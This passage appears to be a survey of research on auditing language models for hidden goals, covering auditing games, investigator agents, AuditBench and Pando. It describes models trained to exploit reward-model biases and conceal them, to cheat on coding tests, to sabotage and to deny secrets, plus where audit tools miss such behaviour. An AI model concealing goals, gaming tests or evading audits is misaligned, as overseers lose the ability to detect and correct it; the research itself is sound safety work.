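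Search did worse when the researchers started from a behaviour. If the query is an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, the engine returns other recipes. When the SAE is applied as the model writes that recipe, latents for reward-model biases appear alongside those for cooking. The researchers also switched the bias latents on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. A search engine cannot provide this causal evidence because it does not interact with the model. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

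The SAE's success depended on its training data, which included the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when Anthropic later tested automated auditors on the same model, the auditors succeeded with an SAE of this kind but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents. Including the documents is fair, since a developer can train an SAE on its own data. But an SAE mostly learns latents for things that appear often and directly in its training data. In a real case, the relevant text might be rare, or the flaw might arise from many texts that each look harmless.

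The Llama replication is a partial exception. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing SAE for ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the documents, and examined the 20 latents most active where the assistant's answer begins. One of them fired both on the documents and when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding pointless decimal places or by recommending a film. In ordinary Llama, however, this latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and only sometimes to machine learning, so an auditor who did not already know the answer could easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

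### Why human games make poor benchmarks

To measure what a tool adds, a researcher needs many audits with the tool and many without it. When Anthropic presented a set of automated auditors in July 2025, it explained why human auditors can hardly run that many. They cannot replay a game once they know the answer. They also differ in skill, so a team may win because of its members rather than its tools, and there are too few experts to average out these differences.

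Suppose a tool raises the chance of winning from 3% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 115 audits with the tool and 115 without. If nobody can play twice, a single comparison would take about 230 auditors or teams. There are games built around other flaws, including one in which the red team trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, but new games do not increase the number of auditors.

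### An agent in the auditor's place

Anthropic built an investigator agent, a language model that runs the whole audit by itself. It has tools for chatting with the target model, searching training data and inspecting the target's internals. After each tool call, the agent forms or revises a hypothesis and chooses the next tool. In one example, it hypothesized from active latents that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by prompting the target with relevant questions. The audit ends when the agent submits a report, which another language model grades against a fixed set of criteria.

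Each run starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent can play the same game many times. The researcher compares the share of runs the agent wins with and without a given tool. Runs are slow compared with other benchmarks. Boyer (2025) reports that a run takes three to eight hours in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on the work.

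The investigator found the hidden aim in 13% of runs on the game the human teams had played, under conditions Anthropic considered realistic. Its main weakness was that it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Anthropic therefore ran many investigators in parallel and gave their findings to another agent, which continued the investigation. This raised the success rate to 42%.

According to Boyer, the further agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. Ten independent runs that each succeed 13% of the time will include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). If the reports came from runs like these, the agent often submitted a wrong answer even though at least one report contained the right one. Recognising the correct explanation among several plausible ones seems to have been a separate bottleneck.

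Anthropic built two other agents alongside the investigator. One designs tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and 88% of its tests separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a target to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review its transcripts. For these games, the researchers had planted each behaviour by writing it into the target's instructions, and Boyer notes that the conversational agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover the behaviour. This would not work on a model with a trained-in flaw, because its instructions would not describe the flaw.

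### What happened when tools were missing

Anthropic ran the investigator with different tools and found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. According to Boyer's notes, an agent seemed to need at least one of the two, and the best setting reached a win rate of 44%. Boyer also writes that the agent did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on all three sets of training data instead of only some of them. The three sets were the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, and the data from two later stages that taught the model to act on the biases. DAIR.AI's summary, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, also reports that SAEs trained only on the pretraining data worked better, and that many failed runs had ignored that data.

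Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later saw the same pattern with a different agent and ordinary search. The agent won more often when it could search only the pretraining data than when it could search everything. With access to everything, it spent most of its effort on the later training stages, apparently because it treated them as the only possible source of bad behaviour. When it was limited to the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

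Restricting the auditor's search to part of the data therefore raised its score. The researchers knew where the documents were, so the restriction gave the agent a hint. A tool's measured value then depends on whether the search is restricted, which has little to do with the tool. In the restricted setting, search is so effective that other tools can add little. An auditor of a real model would not know which part of the data to search, so results from the unrestricted setting better show how useful a tool is.

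### How well agents stand in for people

Anthropic avoids drawing firm conclusions from its agents about which tools would help human auditors. Like people, the agents can fix on a first idea, but they also fail in ways people don't, such as losing track of what they have already learned during a long investigation. Boyer adds that the agents often read only the first page of a tool's output and that it was hard to get them to use some tools at all. A tool that returns long lists of latents will therefore look worse than it would if a careful person read the lists. Agents could also make a tool look better than it would with people, because they can read hundreds of wordy descriptions without getting tired.

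It also notes that planted behaviours may differ from those of real models, and that the investigator was developed on the same game used to test it. Boyer reports that the investigator could uncover harmful content generation in models Anthropic was preparing for release, but missed subtler problems such as blackmail.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. These models were not trained to conceal their aims, so they were easier to catch than the model trained to flatter reward models. But the test also included two harmless models, and the auditors flagged neither. In the earlier game, every team had the same faulty model, so a team that reported hidden motives in any model it saw would not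 have been penalized.

### Natural language autoencoders in the same game

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the same Haiku model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They chose Sonnet because it did not know the paper on the original game. They gave it various combinations of conversation, data search, SAEs and NLAs. This time, they trained both the SAE and the NLA only on generic text, without the synthetic documents.

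To win, an agent had to show that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. A list of odd habits was not enough. Anthropic reports that, without any training data to search, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA over the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions labelled the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

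NLAs also raised the win rate when the agent could search all the training data. They made no difference when it could search only the pretraining data, where they mostly distracted the agent from a search that would have succeeded. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They showed latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for what the habits had in common. NLAs helped by connecting a habit the agent had already noticed to its cause, but they did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

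This is the clearest case so far of an interpretability tool giving an auditor something the other tools did not. The 12–15% is not comparable to the 13% from July 2025. The later experiment used a different auditor and a different setup, and its agents achieved this rate without any training data, which every winning human team had relied on.

The researchers' choice of layer probably made the result better than it would be in a real audit. They placed the NLA just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a latent for reward-model biases there. An NLA two-thirds of the way through often named particular biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have no earlier findings to help choose the layer, but could use more compute to train NLAs at several layers.

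The NLA also began as a copy of the flawed model. Its generic training text did not mention the Oxford paper, but its starting weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out this knowledge. When the NLA mentions reward models, it might therefore be describing the activation it is reading, or it might be repeating knowledge already in its weights, now that it no longer answers as the secretive assistant. Starting an NLA from ordinary Haiku could help distinguish these possibilities. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what is wrong with the model, but it matters for the claim that NLAs read a model's activations.

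The researchers also added a grading rule to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the July 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on it instead of on training data. They froze the new grader before grading all the runs. The change seems justified, since the old rule would have penalised a correct answer for how the auditor reached it. But the older grader may have undervalued interpretability tools, and the NLA's developers decided how to credit the kind of evidence that NLAs produce.

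### Testing the agent instead of the tool

An audit's outcome depends on both the agent and its tools. The experiments above keep the agent fixed and vary the tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to 56 models with hidden behaviours. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the tools fixed and varies the agent, to test how well agents use a sparse autoencoder.

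Each of their 20 tasks gives an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent has to find the latent that best represents the concept in a dictionary of 131,072. It can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and see which latents fire most strongly, or measure how strongly particular latents fire. It then submits one latent. Tan and colleagues compare this latent with one that experts had picked with the help of Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. They use three scores:

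Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

In the first, r_f and r_exp are the average positions of the agent's and the expert's latents in a ranking of the whole dictionary by activation on texts about the concept. If the expert's latent is second on average and the agent's is sixth, the score is 100 × 4/8 = 50. The Activation score measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from other texts, including confusable ones such as English sentences about Portuguese. For the Steering score, a language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expresses the concept. T_f is the rating with the chosen latent, T_base the rating without steering, and T_random the rating with a random direction. The overall score is the average of the three scores. The table gives the expert's scores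 and those of six of the ten agents, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
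| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents are too close to rank, since the overall scores of two of them varied by about two points between runs. Agents nearly matched the expert at finding latents that detect a concept but reached only about half the expert's steering score. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in the agents' ability to find latents with a causal effect. The gap may be partly due to the agents' tools, which let them measure only activations during the search, not a latent's effect on the output. AxBench showed that a latent that detects a concept well may steer poorly, so the agents had to guess which latents would steer well.

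The records of individual searches are more informative than the averages. Looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that fired on sentences about real cats. It rejected the candidate after finding that it also fired on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which suggested that it detected the letters "cat". The same model failed badly when looking for a latent for Portuguese. It ran a sensible test, comparing a Portuguese sentence with its English translation, but submitted the latent even though it scored higher on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms that scored 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed this score as negligible in its report.

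The ranking may reflect general ability more than skill at interpretability, since agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of model capability. Two of the OpenAI models also ran in different software from the rest, which could explain some of the differences. The steering score does not account for broken text. In the real-estate task, Kimi K3 chose a broader latent than GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 and earned a higher steering score, even though 52.5% of its outputs degenerated, compared with 32.5% of theirs.

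Finding a latent for a named concept is also much easier than an audit, where the auditor isn't told what to look for. If agents misread a direct comparison between two numbers in the easier task, some of them will also misread good evidence in an audit. When a tool doesn't improve an agent's win rate, the tool may be uninformative, or the agent may have overlooked what it showed. SAEs' failure to help Sonnet 4.6 is therefore firm evidence only about that agent with those SAEs. Running the same tools with several agents, and checking whether the tools showed the decisive latent or description in the losing runs, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

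## AuditBench: one agent, many tools, 56 models

The audits of the model that flattered reward models all involved a single flaw, so a tool that suited that flaw would have looked useful in general. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026. It gives one agent 56 models to audit and changes only the agent's tools. The researchers later corrected a fault in some of the models and reran every experiment. Results here come from the corrected version unless marked otherwise.

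### The models

Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company, and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show in almost any conversation. Others need a trigger. One version gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another is sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

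Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, because the method affects how easily an auditor can find it. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues found confessions on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents. To reduce this, they used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, rewrote these as innocent answers, and trained the models further in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the innocent answers and examples of the behaviour itself. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions,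 as examples of what not to write. KTO worked better, cutting the rate to 1–2% in the first batch of models. Two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training against confession give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

The fault was in the KTO data, where about 11% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The models therefore learned to finish an answer and then write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted and found this one in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from KTO models. After retraining, the behaviour disappeared from the worst-affected model.

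They also checked that all 56 models show their planted behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama. Their smaller copies, built from Qwen3-14B, are less dependable. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of these against criteria fixed in advance and found that only seven clearly showed the documented behaviour. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, it may be because there was little to find.

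### The agent and its tools

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always set the target's system prompt and hold long conversations with the target. It keeps a research log and writes a file on each behaviour it suspects. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to narrow these down to at most ten files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then counts the run as a success if any of the files captures the target's true behaviour. The agent audits each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, so a tool's overall score comes from 896 runs.

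Sheshadri and colleagues compared chat alone with 12 added tools. Three of these are black-box techniques for getting the target to say things it would normally avoid. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes the user's side of the conversation, as in the earlier auditing game. In text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each technique also has a scaffolded version, in which a second copy of Haiku writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, guided by a hint if the agent gives one. The agent then receives all the answers.

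Another tool gives the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that has already held about 300 conversations with the target. The remaining five tools are white-box: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The table shows the baseline, the three best tools and one that made results worse.

| Added tool | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
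| Scaffolded text completion | The target's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Many messages that the target writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Many answers that continue from leading first words | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | A steered answer next to each normal one | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then with SFT. That is about one more success per model in 16 runs. The tools lowered the success rate on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO.

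### Two cases

Averages don't show how much a tool can help on a particular model. On one of the easier models, which is sceptical about AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE listed latents related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

If the SAE made no difference, a gap this wide would arise less than 2% of the time. But with 672 pairings of a tool with a model, a few would show such a gap by luck. The content of the latents is better evidence that the SAE helped, because it explains why the agent asked about policy. Other tools also helped the agent find the behaviour, raising the count to 14 or 15. The first version of the paper gave 0 wins for chat alone, 3 for the SAE, 14 for the activation oracle and 16 for scaffolded user sampling.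 The SAE's count was therefore the least stable of the four.

No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, however, the agent won 15 times out of 16 on one version of this model in the first set of results. When the model wrote the user's messages, its "users" tended to introduce themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent tried the same introduction, compared the answers with those given to other users, and saw the favouritism.

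### The tool-to-agent gap

Full audits are too expensive for testing every change to a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, they put all of a tool's output into a single prompt and had Haiku make ten guesses. In another, they told Sonnet the true behaviour and asked whether each piece of output would have led an auditor towards it. Some tools that did well on these tests barely helped the agent or made it perform worse. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

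One cause is that agents under-use good tools. They typically called user sampling 5 to 10 times and then went back to ordinary chat, even when told to use it often. With prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing. Scaffolding helps because it doesn't rely on the agent to keep calling the tool with good prompts. The agent's standing instructions may contribute, since they tell it not to spend turns on a tool "just because it exists".

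Noisy tools also distract agents from work that would have succeeded. Agents with Petri's transcripts found the behaviours Petri had elicited, such as an enthusiasm that grows over a long conversation, but missed others they would have found by chatting. Their overall score was about the same as with no tool, even though Petri and ordinary chat reveal different behaviours. Honesty steering did more damage, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agents spent their time investigating them.

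Finally, agents may see good evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the tests' expected answers. The SAE output included a closely related latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tested for this kind of cheating.

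Part of the gap may arise because the judge in some tests without an agent is given the answer. A latent about programming formats looks like strong evidence to a judge that has been told the model cheats on programming tests. The agent gets the same latent in a long list, with nothing to single it out. The test in which Haiku guesses without being given the answer avoids this problem, so it is the fairer comparison with a full audit.

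### Tool, packaging or agent

A low score may reflect the tool itself, how the researchers packaged it, or how the agent used it. Packaging probably explains a good deal of the white-box tools' low scores.

The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle take no input from the agent. Each returns a readout from the same 50 prompts, which include asking the target what it would reveal in debug mode. Winning agents in the earlier game ran NLAs on odd answers they noticed, but an agent here cannot do the same with the SAE. It also cannot ask the activation oracle its own questions, which defeats much of the oracle's purpose.

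The SAE tool also filters its output to keep the list readable. In one filter, Haiku discards groups of latents about the assistant's communication style, which could include latents for flattery and growing enthusiasm. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned this filter's threshold on some of the benchmark's models and found that weaker filtering let in too much noise, so removing the filter would not be a simple fix.

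The honesty tool has a different weakness. Its direction comes from a single pair of replies by a fictional parenting adviser instructed to play down children's problems. When a user asks whether it does this, the adviser admits it in one reply and denies it in the other. The direction may therefore push a model towards making admissions whether or not they are true, which would explain the false confessions.

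Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and either reported or hid it. They also changed how the steering works. For each token, they measure how far the activation h lies along the honesty direction v, which has length 1. Call this distance ρ. If ρ is above a boundary m between honest and dishonest answers, they leave the activation alone. If it is below m, one of their two methods replaces h with

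h + (s − ρ)v

which moves the activation to s, a point typical of honest answers or somewhat beyond. The other method reflects the activation across the boundary, so the least honest activations move the furthest.

On the AuditBench models trained on documents, these tools found about 83–91% of the behaviours, compared with about 35–39% for the original honesty tool. These are the easier models, so the gain could be smaller on the rest. Still, this is good evidence that the original tool's low score came more from how it was built than from the idea of steering towards honesty. Black-box audits can be just as sensitive to the set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri different resources, such as access to a codebase, and reported that the context an automated auditor receives can change what it elicits.

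Packaging may not fully explain the white-box tools' results. One reader of Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement commented that the training against confession targeted prompts and prefills, which are black-box methods. This should have given white-box tools an advantage, but they mostly failed to beat black-box ones. The reader considered this a meaningful setback for auditing with interpretability tools. Another reader agreed, but thought it counted mainly against current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. The improvement in honesty steering supports the second view.

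In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that outperformed the best black-box methods. They planted known behaviours in nearly 600 other versions of Llama, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each of these models describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, AuditBench's standard agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. They ran this test before the faulty models were replaced, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% in the table. The adapter got 50 of the 56 models (89%) to describe their behaviour correctly at least once, but the agent often failed to pick out the correct description.

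The agent is the easiest part to replace. Much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 exist by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A better agent might call a tool more often, recognise a false confession, or work out what a latent about programming formats implies. But it would also learn more from ordinary chat, so the advantage of adding a tool could grow or shrink. AuditBench's ranking was measured with Haiku, and the audits would have to be rerun to know whether it holds for a stronger agent.

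### Sampling error

Scores on any one model are very noisy. If the agent's true chance of success on a model is 35.5%, the standard error over 16 runs is

√(0.355 × 0.645 / 16) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. The agent would win between 2 and 9 of the 16 runs about 97% of the time, so a change from 4 wins to 7 tells us almost nothing about a tool.

Runs on the same model are not independent, because the agent can find some behaviours easily every time and others hardly ever. If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error would be only 1.6 points. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeded on 20 of the models and always failed on the other 36. Its score would be 35.7% in every repeat of the experiment, so it would have no sampling error as a measure of success on these 56 models. But as a prediction for new models, the score would be based on only 56 independent observations, with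 a standard error of 6.4 points. If the four versions of each behaviour also always had the same outcome, there would be only 14 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 13 points.

The truth lies between these extremes. If ρ now stands for the correlation between runs on the same model, the standard error for new models is roughly

√[(0.355 × 0.645 / 896) × (1 + 15ρ)]

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 4.7 points, three times the figure for independent runs. That is probably too low, because the calculation still treats the four versions of a behaviour as unrelated.

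Comparisons between tools are more reliable than single scores, since every tool is tested on the same models. A researcher can take the difference between two tools' scores on each of the 14 behaviours and measure how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation were 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√14, or 6.7 points. Scaffolded text completion's lead of 22.5 points over chat alone would then be well beyond chance. However, its lead of 4.8 points over scaffolded user sampling could be due to chance, as could the gain of 6.7 points from white-box tools on the easiest models. Estimating more precisely how the tools would compare on new behaviours would require testing more behaviours, since more runs on the same models would help little.

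### Ten guesses

Chat alone succeeds in more than a third of runs, which is surprising for models trained to conceal what they do. A commenter on Sheshadri and colleagues' post, who had talked to the researchers about this, gave several reasons. The training against confession works for many behaviours but not at all for others, and it is hard to make a model keep a secret on unfamiliar prompts. The bar for success is also low, because the agent has ten attempts.

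If each guess had an independent 4.3% chance of being right, ten guesses would include a correct one about 35.5% of the time. Real guesses are not independent or equally good, so 4.3% should not be read as the agent's success rate with one guess. Sheshadri and colleagues limit lucky hits by telling the grader to reject vague descriptions. But an agent that knows the usual worries about AI could still list flattery, self-promotion and overcaution without having learned much about the target. Scoring ten guesses from an agent that had never interacted with the target would show how much of the 35.5% comes from such guesses.

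The rule also favors tools that suggest many possible topics. The agent's instructions encourage it to keep uncertain candidates and finish with close to ten, so such a tool can win even if the agent has little confidence in the right topic. A tool that turned a weak suspicion into a firm conclusion would get no extra credit if the suspicion would have been on the list anyway. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten candidates, and as many as nine could be false leads even in a successful run.

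As in the earlier game, every target is faulty, so the scoring does not penalize false alarms. The honesty tool's false confessions lowered its score only by wasting the agent's time. On an unmodified model, they could have led the agent to report ten faults that did not exist. Adding some unmodified models, as Treutlein and colleagues did in their sabotage test, would show how often each tool leads to a false accusation. Reporting how often the agent's most confident guess is right would show how often an auditor could act on that guess without checking the other nine.

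## Separating what a tool adds from what prompting finds

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools that helped most on AuditBench were ways of prompting the target model. Even when a white-box tool raises an auditor's score, prompting might have done as well. Suppose a model turns down loan applications from one postcode and will give that reason if asked. An auditor may discover the rule after seeing an SAE latent for postcodes, but a direct question would also have revealed it, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the SAE revealed something hidden.

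In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. Their benchmark controls for it with some models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one. A white-box tool that extracts information that a model does not reveal should still help when the explanations are missing or false.

### How Pando works

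Each model makes yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten fields. Five fields are numbers, such as a car's price or horsepower, and the other five have two possible values, such as new or used. Depending on the scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system breaks a policy.

For each model, Zhong and colleagues drew a random decision tree, a rule that checks one field after another until it reaches an answer. A tree of depth 1 uses one field, for example "buy the car only if it is used". An example of depth 2 is "buy a used car if it costs under $30,000 and a new one if it costs over $60,000". The deepest trees use four fields. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that followed it more than 95% of the time.

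The models with truthful explanations were trained to add a short reason naming the right fields. Those with false explanations were trained to give the right decision with a reason from another tree, which shares no fields with the real one. The rest were trained only on the decisions. There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, or 720 in total.

To predict a model's decisions, GPT-5.1 reads ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other cases, and the score is the share of the model's decisions it predicts correctly. Both predictors always get the same instructions, and only GPT-5.1's access to one tool's output for the same ten cases varies. Prefilling, the black-box tool, starts the model's answer with its decision and the word "because", then gives GPT-5.1 the next ten tokens.

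### A limit on what any tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions. Call the ten examples D, the model's explanation V, a new case X, the model's decision on it Y, and the tool's output W. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has X and the items in brackets. I is the conditional mutual information between Y and W, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It measures how much someone learns about the decision from the tool if they already have the examples, the explanation and the case. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise Acc\* by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can raise Acc\* further.

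The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. The tool can improve accuracy only by shifting that probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average shift to √(I/2).

The actual gain in accuracy can be much smaller than the bound. If a tool moves the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.6 in half the cases and to 0.8 in the rest, it adds information, but the best guess is still "yes" every time, so accuracy stays the same. The bound is also not useful above 0.5 nats, because it then allows a gain of 50 points, the most possible on a yes-or-no question.

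It also applies only to ideal predictors. GPT-5.1 may miss a pattern in the ten examples, and a tool could help by drawing attention to it without adding any information. One of Pando's baselines gives an idea of how much a tool could help in this way. A program generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts each new case by a vote among the rest. The program uses neither a language model nor the target's internals.

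### Which tools helped

The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
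| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents, chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Voting trees instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradient methods estimate how much a tiny change to each input token would shift the model between "yes" and "no", then add up the results for each field. They are closely related to the pixel-highlighting tools that did poorly on image classifiers. Circuit tracing follows the input's influence through intermediate features to the answer.

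When models explained themselves truthfully, prefilling did best. When explanations were missing or false, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Each predictor received either the model's explanation or a white-box tool's output, never both, so the comparison does not measure what a tool adds when an auditor already has a truthful explanation.

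With false explanations, the voting trees came within 0.2 points of RelP, so better reasoning about the ten examples could have produced nearly all of RelP's gain in that column. The voting trees had an advantage, though, because they were built with the knowledge that the rule was a tree. RelP stayed about 3 points ahead of them in the other two columns.

Stronger evidence that RelP provides new information comes from how well the predictors identified the fields in the rule, which Zhong and colleagues measured with an F1 score. For models without explanations, the score was 78.4% with RelP, 61.6% with the examples alone and 68.0% for the voting trees. RelP's lead over the examples alone grew from 6 points at depth 1 to 23 at depth 4. Even so, accuracy at depth 4 was only about 57–61% for every method, because a tree of that depth has 15 decision points and knowing the four fields does not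 reveal the thresholds.

Gradients help most when examples are scarce. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy was about 10 points for models with missing or false explanations, and it shrank as examples were added. A real auditor could also choose the cases, for instance by changing only whether a car is new or used. Zhong and colleagues did this to confirm which fields mattered to each model, trying 10,000 new values for each field and checking whether the decision changed. This needs no access to the model's internals. In Pando, then, gradients let an auditor ask fewer questions, but they reveal nothing the auditor couldn't learn by asking enough of them.

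### Why most of the white-box tools failed

Zhong and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing task representation from decision computation. A model that reads about a used BMW represents the car's brand and condition regardless of what it decides. Decision computation is how the model uses that information to decide. A tool that reports only what the model represents will list many true facts about the car without showing which ones the model uses to decide.

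To test this, they measured what the scores that each tool gave to five fields in 80 car-buying models depended on. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation came from which field it was, since some words score highly in any model, and another 2% came from whether the field was in the rule. With RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%, and with ordinary gradients, 5% and 19%. The scores from gradient-selected SAE latents depended on neither.

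One model bought a car only if the car was used. RelP gave "condition" the highest score, though the score for "price" was only slightly lower. Some SAE latents were about the condition of items, but others were about BMWs, safety and model years, and nothing indicated which ones affected the decision.

The SAE result may partly reflect the choice of SAEs. They came from Gemma Scope and were not trained on these rules, and the scores depended on the latents' published descriptions. In the earlier auditing game, an SAE's success depended on whether its training data included the relevant documents. How the models were made may matter too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of them and found that the logit lens's performance changed along with the models' general abilities.

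Poor packaging seems a less likely explanation. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of the predictor. It discarded more than 45 ideas, including several based on SAEs, and its best version still relied on RelP. In the two scenarios held out from development, this version scored 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for RelP alone.

### Models that keep a secret

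Pando plants rules, but an auditor may also want to extract a fact that a model knows but denies knowing. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three kinds of model for this. The first gives hints about a secret word, as in the Taboo game described earlier. The second follows an instruction encoded in its prompt but will not reveal the instruction. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

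The auditor, a smaller language model, was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange, and the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret. The table gives the results when the exchange was a direct attempt to extract the secret. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where they measure how similar the best of five guesses was to the actual instruction.

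| Added to the exchange | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
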